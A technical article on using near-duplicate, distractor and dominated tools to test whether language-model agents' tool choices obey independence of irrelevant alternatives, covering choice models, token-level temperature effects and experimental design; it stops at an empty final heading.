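# Near-duplicate and distractor tools as tests of independence of irrelevant alternatives in agent tool choice

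## How an agent chooses a tool, and what independence of irrelevant alternatives requires

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task and calls tools, such as software that sends messages, searches the web or queries a database. The model usually has several tools to choose from. Suppose an agent has three. Tools A and B send email through different services, and tool C creates calendar events. A user asks the agent to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved to Thursday at three, which it could do with either an email or a calendar invitation. Over many runs of the same request, the agent calls A half the time, B a quarter of the time and C a quarter of the time.

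Then somebody connects a second copy of A, which sends the same email through the same service. B may keep its quarter while the two copies of A share A's half, because the new copy adds no capability. Or the new copy may take calls from every tool in proportion to its share, leaving the two copies of A with a third each and B with a sixth. The second outcome fits independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that the ratio of two options' shares does not depend on what other options are available. The original A still has twice B's share after the copy is added.

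An agent that meets this condition behaves as if each tool had a fixed weight across all lists, so anyone who knows the weights can predict the agent's calls on a list it has never seen. Under IIA, a company that lists its email service twice raises its share of these calls from half to two thirds without improving the service.

### From a tool list to a tool call

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside software. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the standard's chapter on tool calls, specifies how this works. Independent developers write and publish servers that provide the tools. The application that runs the model, called the host, contains a client that sends each server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with an entry for each tool. The relevant fields are a name, such as `send_email`;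 a description in ordinary prose; and an input schema, which is a machine-readable specification of the tool's parameters (such as a recipient, a subject and a body). The host gives the model these entries together with the user's request. The model answers with a tool's name and parameter values, the client sends both to the right server as a `tools/call` request, and the result goes back to the model.

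The model never sees the code behind a tool. It selects from the names, descriptions and schemas alone, as Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) stress in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*. Anthropic's programming interface (API) writes the tool definitions into a system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same step for OpenAI's models, and OpenAI bills the definitions as input tokens. Google's Gemini models likewise receive each function's name, parameters and purpose, as Google's *Function calling* explains.

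The model therefore chooses a tool by reading text about it, and that text can differ between tools with identical code or match between tools with quite different code. In public catalogues of MCP tools, Li and colleagues counted 169 entries named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them.

By default, on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, the model decides whether to call a tool at all, and OpenAI's also lets it call several at once. Some of Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject the settings that would force a call. An experimenter therefore has to define what counts as one choice. Li and colleagues turned off parallel calls, recorded which tool the model called, and excluded trials in which the request failed or the model called none of the candidates. The excluded trials made up at most 1.3% of any configuration.

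### Whether a tool can have an exact copy

Choice theorists often imagine a perfect copy of an option, but naming rules make such copies difficult for tools. Under the Model Context Protocol, tool names "SHOULD" be unique within a server, which is a recommendation, weaker than "MUST". This doesn't apply across servers, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The protocol then recommends that the client tell them apart, for instance by putting a server identifier in front of the name.

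Such collisions are common. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, found 775 tools with colliding names, and `search` appeared on 32 servers. When names collide, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, stops with an error, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds prefixes. TanStack's open-source programming library also stops with an error before sending the request. According to its *DuplicateToolNameError*, providers refuse a built-in tool, such as web search, alongside an ordinary function with the same name.

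It is less clear how Anthropic's API handles tools with the same name. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* lists a name collision among the likely causes when Claude never calls a tool, which suggests that duplicates sometimes get through. But the developer Anubhav200311 (2026) reported in *Fix/deduplicate tool names* that the API rejects any request containing them. The developer's proposed fix, for an agent program from the software company Docker, keeps the first tool of each name and drops the rest. With such a filter, a same-named copy would never reach the model, and an experimenter who did not inspect the final prompt would record that the copy had no effect.

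So there is no universal rule, but in practice a copy that reaches the model nearly always has its own name. Li and colleagues probably came closest to a perfect copy. They joined the server name and tool name into a single field, as MCP hosts do, and their tools differed only in the feature under study and two random letters, as in `message-server-xl_send_gmail`. Even then, the copy has its own position in the list, and models often favour the tool listed first.

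### Choice shares, odds and Luce's rule

The menu is the set of tools shown to the model for one choice. A tool's choice share is the fraction of repeated trials, with the same request and the same menu, in which the model picks it. The odds of B against A are B's share divided by A's share, so in the email example they start at 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats, and here they start at −0.69. Doubling the odds always adds 0.69 nats, halving them subtracts 0.69, and log-odds of zero mean equal shares. Trials without a tool call lower both shares by the same factor, so they do not affect the odds.

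Log-odds have no finite value when the model never picks one of the two tools. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, which used tools for filing software issues, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus picked a tool with the same parameter format in every trial, so the statistical model gave no finite estimate of the preference.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the classic account of how shares should behave across menus in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Write P(i, S) for the share of option i when the menu is S. Luce's rule gives every option a fixed positive weight w(i) and sets

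P(i, S) = w(i) / W(S),

where W(S) is the sum of the weights of everything on the menu. Luce derived the weights from an axiom about choosing in stages. Take a large menu and any smaller set within it that contains i. The chance of picking i from the large menu must equal the chance that the pick falls somewhere in the smaller set, multiplied by the chance of picking i when only the smaller set is on offer.

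IIA follows from the rule in two lines:

P(i, S) / P(j, S) = [w(i) / W(S)] / [w(j) / W(S)]

= w(i) / w(j).

The ratio depends only on the two weights, not on the menu. Conversely, if no share is zero and the ratios never change, the shares on the largest menu will serve as weights for all the smaller ones.

Economists call the same rule the multinomial logit. They write each weight as the exponential of a utility, w(i) = exp(u(i)), so the log-odds of i against j equal u(i) − u(j). Users of AI systems often reason as if a similar rule held. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) gives the example of commercial services that return a probability for each option on a list. Customers set thresholds on these probabilities and compare them across calls, which makes sense only if each probability depends on the option and the text but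 not on the other options listed.

Li and colleagues used a conditional logit to estimate how strongly names, descriptions and schemas influence tool choice. This model is Luce's rule with weights that depend on a tool's features and its place in the list. Any study that fits it assumes constant ratios, so even a convincing coefficient is not evidence for them. The study also did not compare ratios across menu sizes, because it fitted menus of two, three and five tools separately.

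Kenneth Arrow's condition of the same name, from voting theory, is different. It requires a society's ranking of two candidates to depend only on how each voter ranks those two against each other. It applies to methods of combining many people's rankings into one and does not involve choice probabilities, so an agent's tool calls can neither satisfy nor violate it.

### Random utility and regularity

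Luce's rule is a demanding version of the idea that options have stable utilities. A looser version is the random-utility model. On each trial every option has a utility with a fixed part and a random part,

U(i) = u(i) + e(i),

and the chooser takes the option whose utility is highest. The share P(i, S) is then the probability that U(i) exceeds U(j) for every other option j in S. For a language model the random part stands for whatever varies between otherwise identical runs, such as the random draws by which the model generates its text. The one restriction is that neither the fixed parts nor the joint distribution of the random parts may depend on the menu.

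If the random parts are independent of one another and follow a particular skewed curve, the Gumbel distribution, the model reduces to Luce's rule. But the random parts can also be correlated. Suppose that tool A and its copy have almost the same utility on every trial, and a tiny difference decides which is higher. The agent then picks the copy only on trials where it would otherwise have picked A, so B keeps its quarter of the calls. IIA fails in that case, even though every tool's utility is stable. Finding that a copy changes the odds therefore refutes Luce's fixed weights, but not the wider model.

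To reject the whole class one needs a different observation. Every random-utility model implies regularity: adding an option z never raises the share of an option already there. In symbols,

P(i, S ∪ {z}) ≤ P(i, S),

where S ∪ {z} is the old menu plus z. The reason is short. Any trial in which i beats everything on the old menu and also beats z is, to begin with, a trial in which i beats everything on the old menu. If the agent's use of A climbed from 50% to 55% after the list had gained a tool, no choice of distribution for the random parts would rescue the model.

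### Debreu's records and the two buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection to Luce within a year, in a 1960 review of the book for the *American Economic Review*. He imagined a listener choosing among three records, one of a Debussy quartet and two of Beethoven's eighth symphony, played by the same orchestra under different conductors. The listener chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven three times in five and is indifferent between the two Beethovens, so the weights are 3, 2 and 2. When all three records are available, Luce's rule therefore gives the Debussy a share of 3/7 and the Beethovens a combined 4/7. Adding a second recording of the same symphony makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy, even though the listener prefers the Debussy to either recording alone.

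Debreu anticipated the objection that the two Beethoven records should count as one option. He asked in response how far one can redefine the options to suit the axiom before the axiom becomes a tautology.

Transport economists use vehicles in their version of this example, and Rajput and colleagues treat the two versions as one problem. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. A blue bus then starts on the same route, with the same timetable and fares. Under Luce's rule, the car, the red bus and the blue bus each get a third of commuters, so a sixth of all commuters stop driving even though the new bus differs only in colour. By common sense, half would still drive and a quarter would take each bus. The odds of the car against the red bus would then rise from 1 to 2, a log-odds shift of 0.69 nats, where IIA allows none. Economists and psychologists later built models that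 allow such substitution, such as the nested logit and elimination by aspects.

Anyone who studies tools can also give the reply that Debreu foresaw, by counting A and its copy as a single tool and adding up their shares. That is harmless if the experimenter settles what counts as the same tool before seeing the data, but the line is hard for a developer to draw. When Li and colleagues renamed the `to` parameter of an email tool to `receiver`, the tool stayed competitive with the original. When they renamed it to `recipient_id`, the models mostly avoided the tool, perhaps because that name suggests an account number and the request supplied an address. Either edit would look trivial in a code review, but only the first comes close to producing a duplicate like the blue bus.

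### Copies, distractors and dominated tools

A tool added to the menu can be a near-duplicate, a distractor or a dominated tool. A near-duplicate does the same job as an existing tool and differs only in name, wording or parameter format, like the email tool that uses `receiver` instead of `to`. A distractor is a tool that is wrong for the request. It may have nothing to do with the task, like a currency converter on a menu for sending email, or it may look close to what is needed, like a tool that only saves a draft. A dominated tool, or decoy, could do the job but is worse than one existing tool in every respect shown. An example is an email tool that resembles A except that its description lists slower delivery and a lower limit on message length.

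Whether a tool is a near-duplicate or a distractor can depend on the request. In another comparison by Li and colleagues, two email tools were alike except that one had an optional field for copying in a third person. When the request mentioned no such person, the five models picked the tool with the extra field in 45% to 63% of trials, so the plainer tool was in effect a near-duplicate. When the request asked for a copy to somebody, all five models picked the tool with the field every time, so the plainer tool was a distractor, although its entry had not changed.

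If the new tool resembles A, the odds of choosing B over A can stay the same, as IIA requires. They can rise because the new tool takes its share mainly from A. This is the similarity effect, and the blue bus is the extreme case. The odds can also fall because the new tool makes A look better compared with the other tools, which is the attraction effect. The table shows all three outcomes using the shares from the email example.

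| | Before | Odds unchanged | Similarity effect | Attraction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 25% | 55% |
| New tool resembling A | – | 33% | 25% | 5% |
| B | 25% | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| C (calendar) | 25% | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| Log-odds of B against A | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | −1.01 |

The last column shows the strong form of the attraction effect, in which A's own share rises, and this violates regularity. A weaker form would be consistent with regularity. If A had fallen to 48%, B and C to 22% each, and the new tool had taken 8%, the odds would still have shifted in A's favour, but no existing tool's share would have risen, and some random-utility model could fit the result.

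An unrelated distractor makes a sharp test because a sensible agent hardly ever calls it. Under regularity, adding a tool cannot raise any existing tool's share. Since the shares must still sum to one, no existing share can fall by more than the new tool takes. If the agent sends 1% of its calls to the currency converter, then A, B and C can each lose at most one percentage point, and none can gain. If it never calls the converter, the other shares must stay exactly the same under every random-utility model.

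## What each pattern implies for random-utility models

Suppose an agent chooses among three tools, A, B and C, with choice shares of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 on some request. A developer then adds B′, a near-duplicate of B with the same average utility. Even if the average utilities of A, B and C don't change, the new shares also depend on how closely the utilities of B and B′ move together from one trial to the next.

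Under Luce's rule, B′ has the same weight as B, so the weights now sum to 1.30 and every existing share shrinks by the same factor. Under full substitution, B′ takes calls only from B. A nested logit, explained below, covers the cases in between with a parameter m that runs from 1 (Luce's rule) to 0 (full substitution).

| | Before | Luce's rule | Nested logit, m = 0.5 | Full substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
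| A | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.231 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| B′ | – | 0.231 | 0.189 | 0.150 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.178 | 0.200 |
| Odds of A against C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pair shift (nats) | – | 0 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Pooled shift (nats) | – | −0.69 | −0.35 | 0 |

The pair shift is the change in the log-odds of A against the original B, and the pooled shift is the change in the log-odds of A against B and B′ combined. Before B′ is added, both log-odds are ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51. Under full substitution, the log-odds of A against B rise to ln(0.50/0.15) = 1.20, a pair shift of ln 2, while the log-odds of A against B and B′ combined stay at 0.51, so the pooled shift is zero. Under Luce's rule, A still has five thirds of B's share, so the pair shift is zero. B and B′ together have a share of 0.462 against A's 0.385, so the pooled shift is −ln 2. Rajput and colleagues built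 their clone test on these two sets of predictions.

The pair shift exceeds the pooled shift by ln 2 in every column because the two copies split their calls evenly, which real near-duplicates rarely do. If the original keeps a fraction s of the pair's calls, the gap between the shifts is −ln s, so an original that keeps two thirds gives a gap of 0.41. The gap measures how evenly the copies share calls. Only the positions of the two shifts relative to zero give information about substitution.

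The odds of A against C are 2.5 under all three models. An experimenter who compared only tools that were not copied, such as A and C, would conclude that IIA held under every model, including the one in which B loses half its calls and its rivals lose none. Distinguishing the models requires odds that involve the copied tool.

### Nested logit, probit and elimination by aspects

A nested logit sorts the menu into groups, called nests, and applies Luce's rule twice, first among the nests and then within the chosen one. If the tools in a nest have weights w, the whole nest competes with the weight

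(sum of w^(1/m))^m.

A tool alone in its nest keeps its ordinary weight. A nest holding B and B′ has weight (2 × 0.3^(1/m))^m = 2^m × 0.3, which is 0.424 when m is 0.5. The weights then sum to 1.124, and A's share is 0.50/1.124 = 0.445. Since the copies split the nest equally, each has an effective weight of 2^(m−1) × 0.3. The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1−m), and the odds of A against the two copies together shrink by a factor of 2^m. In logs,

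pair shift = (1 − m) ln 2, pooled shift = −m ln 2.

If the model chooses the copies at unequal rates, −ln s replaces ln 2 in both formulas. The ratio of the pooled shift to the gap between the shifts is still −m, so an experimenter can estimate m without perfect copies.

The nested logit keeps the Gumbel distribution for the random part of each tool's utility but lets those parts be correlated within a nest. According to *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, 1 − m measures that correlation, and when m is 1 in every nest the model reduces to the multinomial logit. The correlation can come from features the model leaves out. In Bierlaire's lecture slides *Nested logit*, travel time is the only feature modeled explicitly, so anything else commuters like or dislike about buses enters the random part of utility for both the red and the blue bus. Likewise, when an analyst codes only a few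 features of tools, everything else in their descriptions falls into the random part, and near-duplicates share most of it.

Algebraically, m can exceed 1, but the model is then no longer a random-utility model. With m = 2 in the example, adding a copy of B would raise B's own share from 0.300 to 0.316.

The probit model gives the random parts a joint normal distribution, so an analyst can set a separate correlation for every pair of tools instead of sorting them into nests. The documentation of the statistics package Stata ties the plausibility of IIA to whether the errors are independent across options. The three-tool example has no simple formula under a probit, but a two-tool version does. Let A and B each take half the calls, with independent random parts of equal variance, and add a copy of B whose random part has correlation r with the original's and none with A's. A's new share is

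1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2) / 2π.

Consider a probit model with three tools whose utilities have equal means and variances. Two are near-duplicates whose utilities have correlation r, and the third is independent of both. The probability of choosing the third tool is one third at r = 0, the same as under Luce's rule, and rises to 0.385 at r = 0.5 and 0.449 at r = 0.9. Full substitution between the near-duplicates would make it one half, so two tools can have highly correlated utilities across trials and still fall well short of full substitution.

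Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, treats each tool as a set of weighted aspects, such as "sends email" or "accepts attachments". The chooser draws an aspect from those of the available tools with probability proportional to its weight, discards every tool that lacks it, and repeats until one tool remains. In a similar model that Frank Restle proposed in 1962, a choice between two options depends only on the aspects they do not share, according to Indiana University's *Heuristic Choice Models*.

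Suppose A, B and C have one aspect each, with weights 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If B′ has B's aspect and no other of any weight, substitution is full: the chooser still draws that aspect 30% of the time, and some trivial difference then decides between the copies. If the copies instead share one aspect of weight 0.15 and each have another of weight 0.15 to themselves, the weights sum to 1.15, A's share is 0.435, and each copy gets 0.196. A nested logit with m = 0.585 yields the same shares, so adding one copy cannot distinguish it from elimination by aspects. Adding a second copy of the same kind would barely help, because A's share would be 0.385 under elimination by aspects and 0.394 under the nested logit.

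Tversky proved that elimination by aspects can always be represented as choosing the option with the highest random utility, even though it eliminates options in stages. This works because all the aspects can be drawn in a random order before the menu is known. That order ranks every possible tool independently of the menu, and the chooser takes the highest-ranked tool on offer. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, derive the rule from aspects whose utilities are random and independent, and show that the multinomial logit is a special case.

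Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, offer a related model and an answer to Debreu's worry that options could be redefined to suit the axiom. They call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other leaves the shares of all other options unchanged. To test whether tools B and B′ are duplicates, an experimenter would compare the menu A, B, C with the menu A, B′, C. The test identifies duplicates before they appear together on a menu, so predictions about adding a copy are no longer circular. Passing it does not imply substitution, because under Luce's rule any two tools of equal weight pass, even if they do unrelated jobs, and adding the second still takes calls from A.

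Their model also covers tools that overlap only partly. In one example, an airline flies to two destinations and two rivals fly to one each. A traveller who is indifferent between the destinations and does not care about the airline picks the larger airline three times in four against either rival alone, and half the time against both. Luce's rule, fitted to the two-airline menus, would predict three times in five against both. The two small airlines together duplicate the large one, although neither does so alone. Two single-purpose tools, one for emails and one for calendar invitations, could together duplicate a tool that sends both in the same way. A random-utility model can reproduce this pattern, but elimination by aspects cannot, even approximately.

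### When an existing tool gains share

In all these models, adding a tool can reduce one rival's share of calls more than another's, but it cannot increase any rival's share. Suppose D is a dominated version of B, slower and with a lower limit on message length, and adding D changes the shares as follows.

| | Before | Strong attraction | Weak attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
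| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| D | – | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Change in log-odds of A against B | – | −0.20 | −0.07 |

No random-utility model with menu-independent utilities can produce the rise in B's share from 0.30 to 0.33. By the regularity argument, adding D to the menu cannot raise B's share above 0.30, because B beats A, C and D only on trials where it also beats A and C.

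A real increase in B's share when D is added counts against the assumption that the utilities of A, B and C have the same joint distribution whether or not D is listed. The increase must be in B's own share, not in the combined share of B and a copy, B′. Under Luce's rule, adding an exact copy raises the combined share from 0.30 to 0.46, so a vendor's gain in calls from listing a service twice doesn't violate the assumption.

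In the weak case, the odds move towards B but no existing share rises. This violates Luce's rule, but a random-utility model can fit it. Suppose D has the highest utility on 8% of trials, and on those trials A comes second five times in eight, B once and C twice. Removing D then returns the shares to exactly 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The same construction works whenever one tool joins a menu and no existing share increases, so data from two such menus can refute random utility only if an existing tool's share rises, which violates regularity.

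The random-utility model that accommodates weak attraction is strange, though, because in it D, an inferior version of B, competes mostly with A. If we add the reasonable assumption that a tool that is worse in every respect always has the lower utility, the model makes the much stricter prediction that the agent never picks D and that adding D changes no other share. Weak attraction refutes this stricter model but not the general one.

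Larger experiments can catch violations that regularity misses. As Gul and colleagues note, Jean-Claude Falmagne gave the full set of necessary and sufficient conditions in 1978. One of them concerns two added tools. Suppose A keeps its 0.50 when either of two copies of B joins the menu alone, but drops to 0.45 when both join. No share has risen at any step. Still, if the first copy never beats A on trials that A would otherwise win, and neither does the second, the two of them cannot beat A by appearing together. In general, for any option i on a menu S and any new options y and z,

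P(i, S) − P(i, S ∪ {y}) − P(i, S ∪ {z}) + P(i, S ∪ {y, z}) ≥ 0,

because the left side is the probability that i wins on S but loses to both newcomers. Here it comes to −0.05, which rules out random utility.

Gul and colleagues also suggest how an attraction effect might arise. In their model, attributes can only make an option more popular. If some attributes could make an option less popular, the model would no longer be a random-utility model, but a decoy that shared a high price with an existing option would make the price count less against that option. With tools, adding a second slow service might make slowness count less against the first.

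### When one average covers different requests

The shares discussed so far come from one request repeated many times. Usage logs combine many different requests, and the combined shares can show an apparent similarity effect even when the choices for each request follow Luce's rule.

A hypothetical agent has two tools, A and B, and receives two equally common types of request. It chooses A over B by 9 to 1 on one type and B over A by 9 to 1 on the other, so each tool gets half the calls on average. Someone then adds a copy of B, and Luce's rule holds exactly within each type.

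| | A's share before | A's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that favour A | 0.900 | 0.9/1.1 = 0.818 |
| Requests that favour B | 0.100 | 0.1/1.9 = 0.053 |
| Average | 0.500 | 0.435 |

Luce's rule applied directly to the averages would predict 0.333 for A. An analyst who saw only the averages would compute a pair shift of 0.43 and a pooled shift of −0.26, and conclude that the agent treats the copies as close substitutes, with m near 0.37. But the pair shift is zero on every request. A's average stays above 0.333 because the copy has little weight where A is strong, and A has few calls to lose where B is strong. If the agent favoured each tool by 99 to 1 on its own type of request, A's average would be 0.493, almost the same as under full substitution. The more clearly each request suits one tool, the stronger this false appearance of substitution becomes. Computing the log-odds shift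 for each request before averaging removes it.

Economists call this kind of mixture a mixed logit. It averages Luce's rule over a distribution of weights, and an average over finitely many types is also called a latent class model. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate any random-utility model as closely as one likes. Gul and colleagues proved a matching result for finite sets of options, where the random-utility models are exactly the mixtures of Luce rules and the limits of those mixtures. So a chooser that follows Luce's rule on each request, with weights that vary across requests, can reproduce any pooled shares consistent with random utility to any desired accuracy. Pooled data therefore cannot show that the agent treats the copies as substitutes on any one request.

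The odds between bystander tools can sometimes reveal that request types are mixed. Suppose the original shares of 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C are the average over two equally common request types, one with shares of 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 and the other with 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. After a copy of B is added, applying Luce's rule within each type gives average shares of 0.430 for A, 0.212 for each copy of B and 0.145 for C. The odds of A against C rise from 2.5 to 2.96, although neither tool has changed. Under all three models in the opening table, those odds would stay at 2.5. C loses 27% of its share and A only 14%, because C's calls came mostly from the requests on which B is popular.

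If the mix of requests stays the same, averaging across requests cannot create a violation of regularity, because a new tool that doesn't raise B's share on any request cannot raise B's average share. Comparing logs from before and after a release can produce an apparent violation, since users may have started sending more of the requests that suit B.

Repeating one request does not entirely rule out a mixture either. Many models write out reasoning before they call a tool, and the reasoning differs between runs. If one line of reasoning leads strongly to A and another to B, the choice share is an average over lines of reasoning, just as the share in a log is an average over requests.

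### Softmax within a prompt and across prompts

Language models sample each token, a short piece of text, by a rule that exactly matches the multinomial logit. This might suggest that they must satisfy IIA. The model assigns a score to every possible token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. This is Luce's rule with exp(score) as the weight. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that sampling this way is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each score and picking the highest total.

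However, it holds within a single prompt, while IIA compares choices across menus. Any positive shares on one menu fit a softmax perfectly, since their logarithms can serve as the scores. When a developer adds a tool, its name and description enter the prompt, and the model recomputes every score from the new text, so the gap between the scores of A and B can change. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat IIA across prompts as something to test, and in their portfolio experiment it was among the weakest of six rationality measures.

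McFadden and Train describe a long-standing econometric model with this structure, the "mother logit", in which each option's score may depend on the features of every option on the menu. It can approximate any choice model that is continuous in its inputs, including models that violate random utility. A final softmax therefore places almost no restriction on a language model's behaviour across menus.

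*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an illustrative example of how far scores can move. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important" when "not at all important" is also available. Without that third answer, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The log-odds between "very important" and "not very important" differ by 0.88 nats between the two cases, which breaks IIA. Adding "not at all important" also raises the share of "very important" from 75% to 84%, which breaks regularity. The options here are survey answers, but the softmax does not rule out the same pattern with tools.

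If a model did keep its scores fixed, as some decision models do by scoring each option separately, copies would reduce the other tools' shares exactly as Luce's rule predicts. In the three-tool example, five copies of B would cut A's share from 0.50 to 0.20. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting from each option's score the logarithm of the number of copies in its group, including the original. With one exact copy, the correction is ln 2 and returns A's share to 0.50. Luce's rule and full substitution also differ by ln 2 in the pair shift they predict.

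They also point out that the correction works only if it comes after the adjustment for temperature, a setting that divides all scores by a constant before the softmax. Temperatures below 1 concentrate choices on the leading options. The order matters because temperature rescales everything already in the scores, including the effect of a copy. If a model picks a tool with a single token and shows full substitution at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 each share becomes proportional to its square. Adding a copy of B then raises A's share of calls from 0.658 to 0.746. The same scores are therefore compatible with random utility at temperature 1 but not at 0.5. A model that satisfies IIA in this one-token setting satisfies it at every temperature, because the score gap between two tools is the same in every menu and remains so when all scores are divided by a constant.

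### Tool names that begin alike

Tool names usually span several tokens, which the model generates in order. If B is `send_email`, B′ is `send_gmail`, and the other names start differently, the shared beginning acts like a nest, because the model chooses between `send` and its alternatives before it chooses between the two endings.

At temperature 1, sampling token by token gives the same shares as sampling whole names, because the probability of a name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At other temperatures the shares differ, because in practice developers apply temperature to each token separately, as *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives the example of a model that assigns probability 0.3 to each of three actions, "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", and the remaining 0.1 to irrelevant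 answers. The first word is "tap" with probability 0.6 and "close" with probability 0.3, so lowering the temperature favors the two "tap" actions over "close door", although all three were equally likely at temperature 1.

The same mechanism can produce what looks like a strong attraction effect when a tool is copied. Suppose the model follows Luce's rule exactly at temperature 1, and the developer runs it at 0.5, which squares the probabilities and renormalizes them. Before the copy is added, A has a probability of 0.658, B 0.237 and C 0.105. Afterwards, the first token shared by B and its copy, `send`, has a probability of 0.462 at temperature 1, against 0.385 for A's first token and 0.154 for C's. Squaring and renormalizing gives 0.554 for `send`, which the two copies split equally. B's share therefore rises from 0.237 to 0.277, an apparent violation of regularity caused by the shared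 first token and the lower temperature.

In general, copies that share their first token and then split evenly behave like a nest with m = 1/T at temperature T. A temperature of 0.5 corresponds to m = 2, which is outside the random-utility range, and gives a pair shift of −0.69. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent switches from always calling A to always calling one of the copies.

These nests depend on the text of the tools' names, not on what the tools do. If a host prefixes each tool's name with the server's name, unrelated tools from the same server have names that begin alike, while copies from different servers do not. To attribute a shift to what the tools do, an experimenter must either sample at temperature 1 or give the copies names that differ at the first token.

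### What a wrong model does to inferred utilities

People often estimate an agent's preferences from a single menu and use the estimates to predict its choices on others. If the menu contains an unnoticed duplicate, the estimates depend heavily on the assumed model. Suppose the agent follows full substitution, so that adding a copy of B splits B's share of 0.30 evenly between the two copies and leaves A at 0.50 and C at 0.20. An analyst who fits a multinomial logit to the expanded menu estimates a utility gap between A and B of ln(0.50/0.15) = 1.20 nats. The gap on the original menu was ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51 nats, so the logit overstates it by ln 2.

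The fitted logit even ranks B below C, although the agent chose B more often than C, by 0.30 to 0.20, before B was duplicated. If the developer removes the duplicate, the model predicts shares of 0.588 for A, 0.176 for B and 0.235 for C, while the agent returns to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

The bias grows with the number of copies. With k equally liked versions of B on the menu, including the original, it is ln k under full substitution and (1 − m) ln k under a nested logit, so five versions can distort the gap by up to 1.61 nats. An analyst who fitted a model like the one Li and colleagues used, which explains choices by features of the tools, would attribute this bias to whatever sets A apart from the copies. If A had the longest description, the analyst would overestimate how much the agent likes long descriptions.

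Merging the copies before the analysis protects against this only if they are full substitutes. Under Luce's rule, the agent chooses one of the two copies with probability 0.462 and A with probability 0.385, so an analyst who counts the copies as one tool would infer that the agent prefers B to A by 0.18 nats. The agent actually prefers A to B by 0.51 nats, so merging understates A's advantage by the same ln 2.

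## What an experiment must control

An experimenter has to estimate true choice shares from counts of calls, which depend on list order and chance as well as on the tools. A workable design compares a base menu of two tools, A and B, with larger menus that each add one tool. In the worked examples below, the model picks A in 60% of base-menu trials and B in 40%.

Using a few small menus keeps the test feasible. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that if a test must catch every possible violation of IIA, the number of observations it needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the combined size of the menus it covers. Ten tools can form 1,013 menus of two or more, with a combined size of 5,110. For twenty tools, the combined size is about 10.5 million. The bound is low for a few menus of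 two or three tools, but the test's result then applies only to those menus.

### Choosing requests

The experiment should use requests on which the model picks both A and B fairly often. If the model picks A 95% of the time, the experimenter needs about five times as many calls to measure the log-odds as precisely as at an even split.

Rajput and colleagues found suitable items in a separate selection run and never used that run as a measurement. Reusing it would create false effects. Suppose the model chooses A 90% of the time on some request. In a selection run of ten calls, there is a 7% chance that it chooses A seven times or fewer, which makes the request look contested. If that run also served as the base-menu measurement, A's share would appear to rise to 90% when any tool was added, which would look like a violation of regularity.

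In addition to an average near 50%, the selection rule should require that the model picks each tool at least sometimes in both orders, because a model that always takes the first-listed tool averages 50% across the two orders on every request. Results from requests chosen this way apply only to contested requests. About a quarter of Rajput and colleagues' items qualified.

### A graded series of additions

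The added tools should run from a near-perfect copy of B to something with no connection to it.

| Added tool | How it differs from B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | Name only | Substitution between the closest possible duplicates |
| Paraphrase | Same facts in other words | Whether substitution survives rewording |
| Changed schema | `to` becomes `receiver` | Whether substitution survives a new parameter format |
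| Dominated version | Slower, with a lower message limit | Attraction effect and regularity |
| Unrelated tool | A currency converter with an entry of equal length | The effect of a longer list |

Rajput and colleagues used one paraphrase per item and propose varying how close it is to the original in future work. The unrelated tool is the control, because adding any tool lengthens the prompt and may push other entries further down. Only the part of a near-duplicate's effect that exceeds the unrelated tool's effect can be attributed to resemblance.

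Each added tool needs its own check. For a copy B′, the experimenter offers the model only A and B′, which shows whether it picks B′ over A as often as it picks B over A. For the dominated version D, the experimenter offers only B and D, and the model should nearly always pick B, whichever is listed first. If it doesn't, D is not worse in any way that affects the model's choices.

D must also be worse than B, but not worse than A in every respect. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment, the third option was worse than both of the others. This tests IIA fairly but can't show an attraction effect, because the decoy doesn't favour either option over the other.

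### Orders, sessions and repeats

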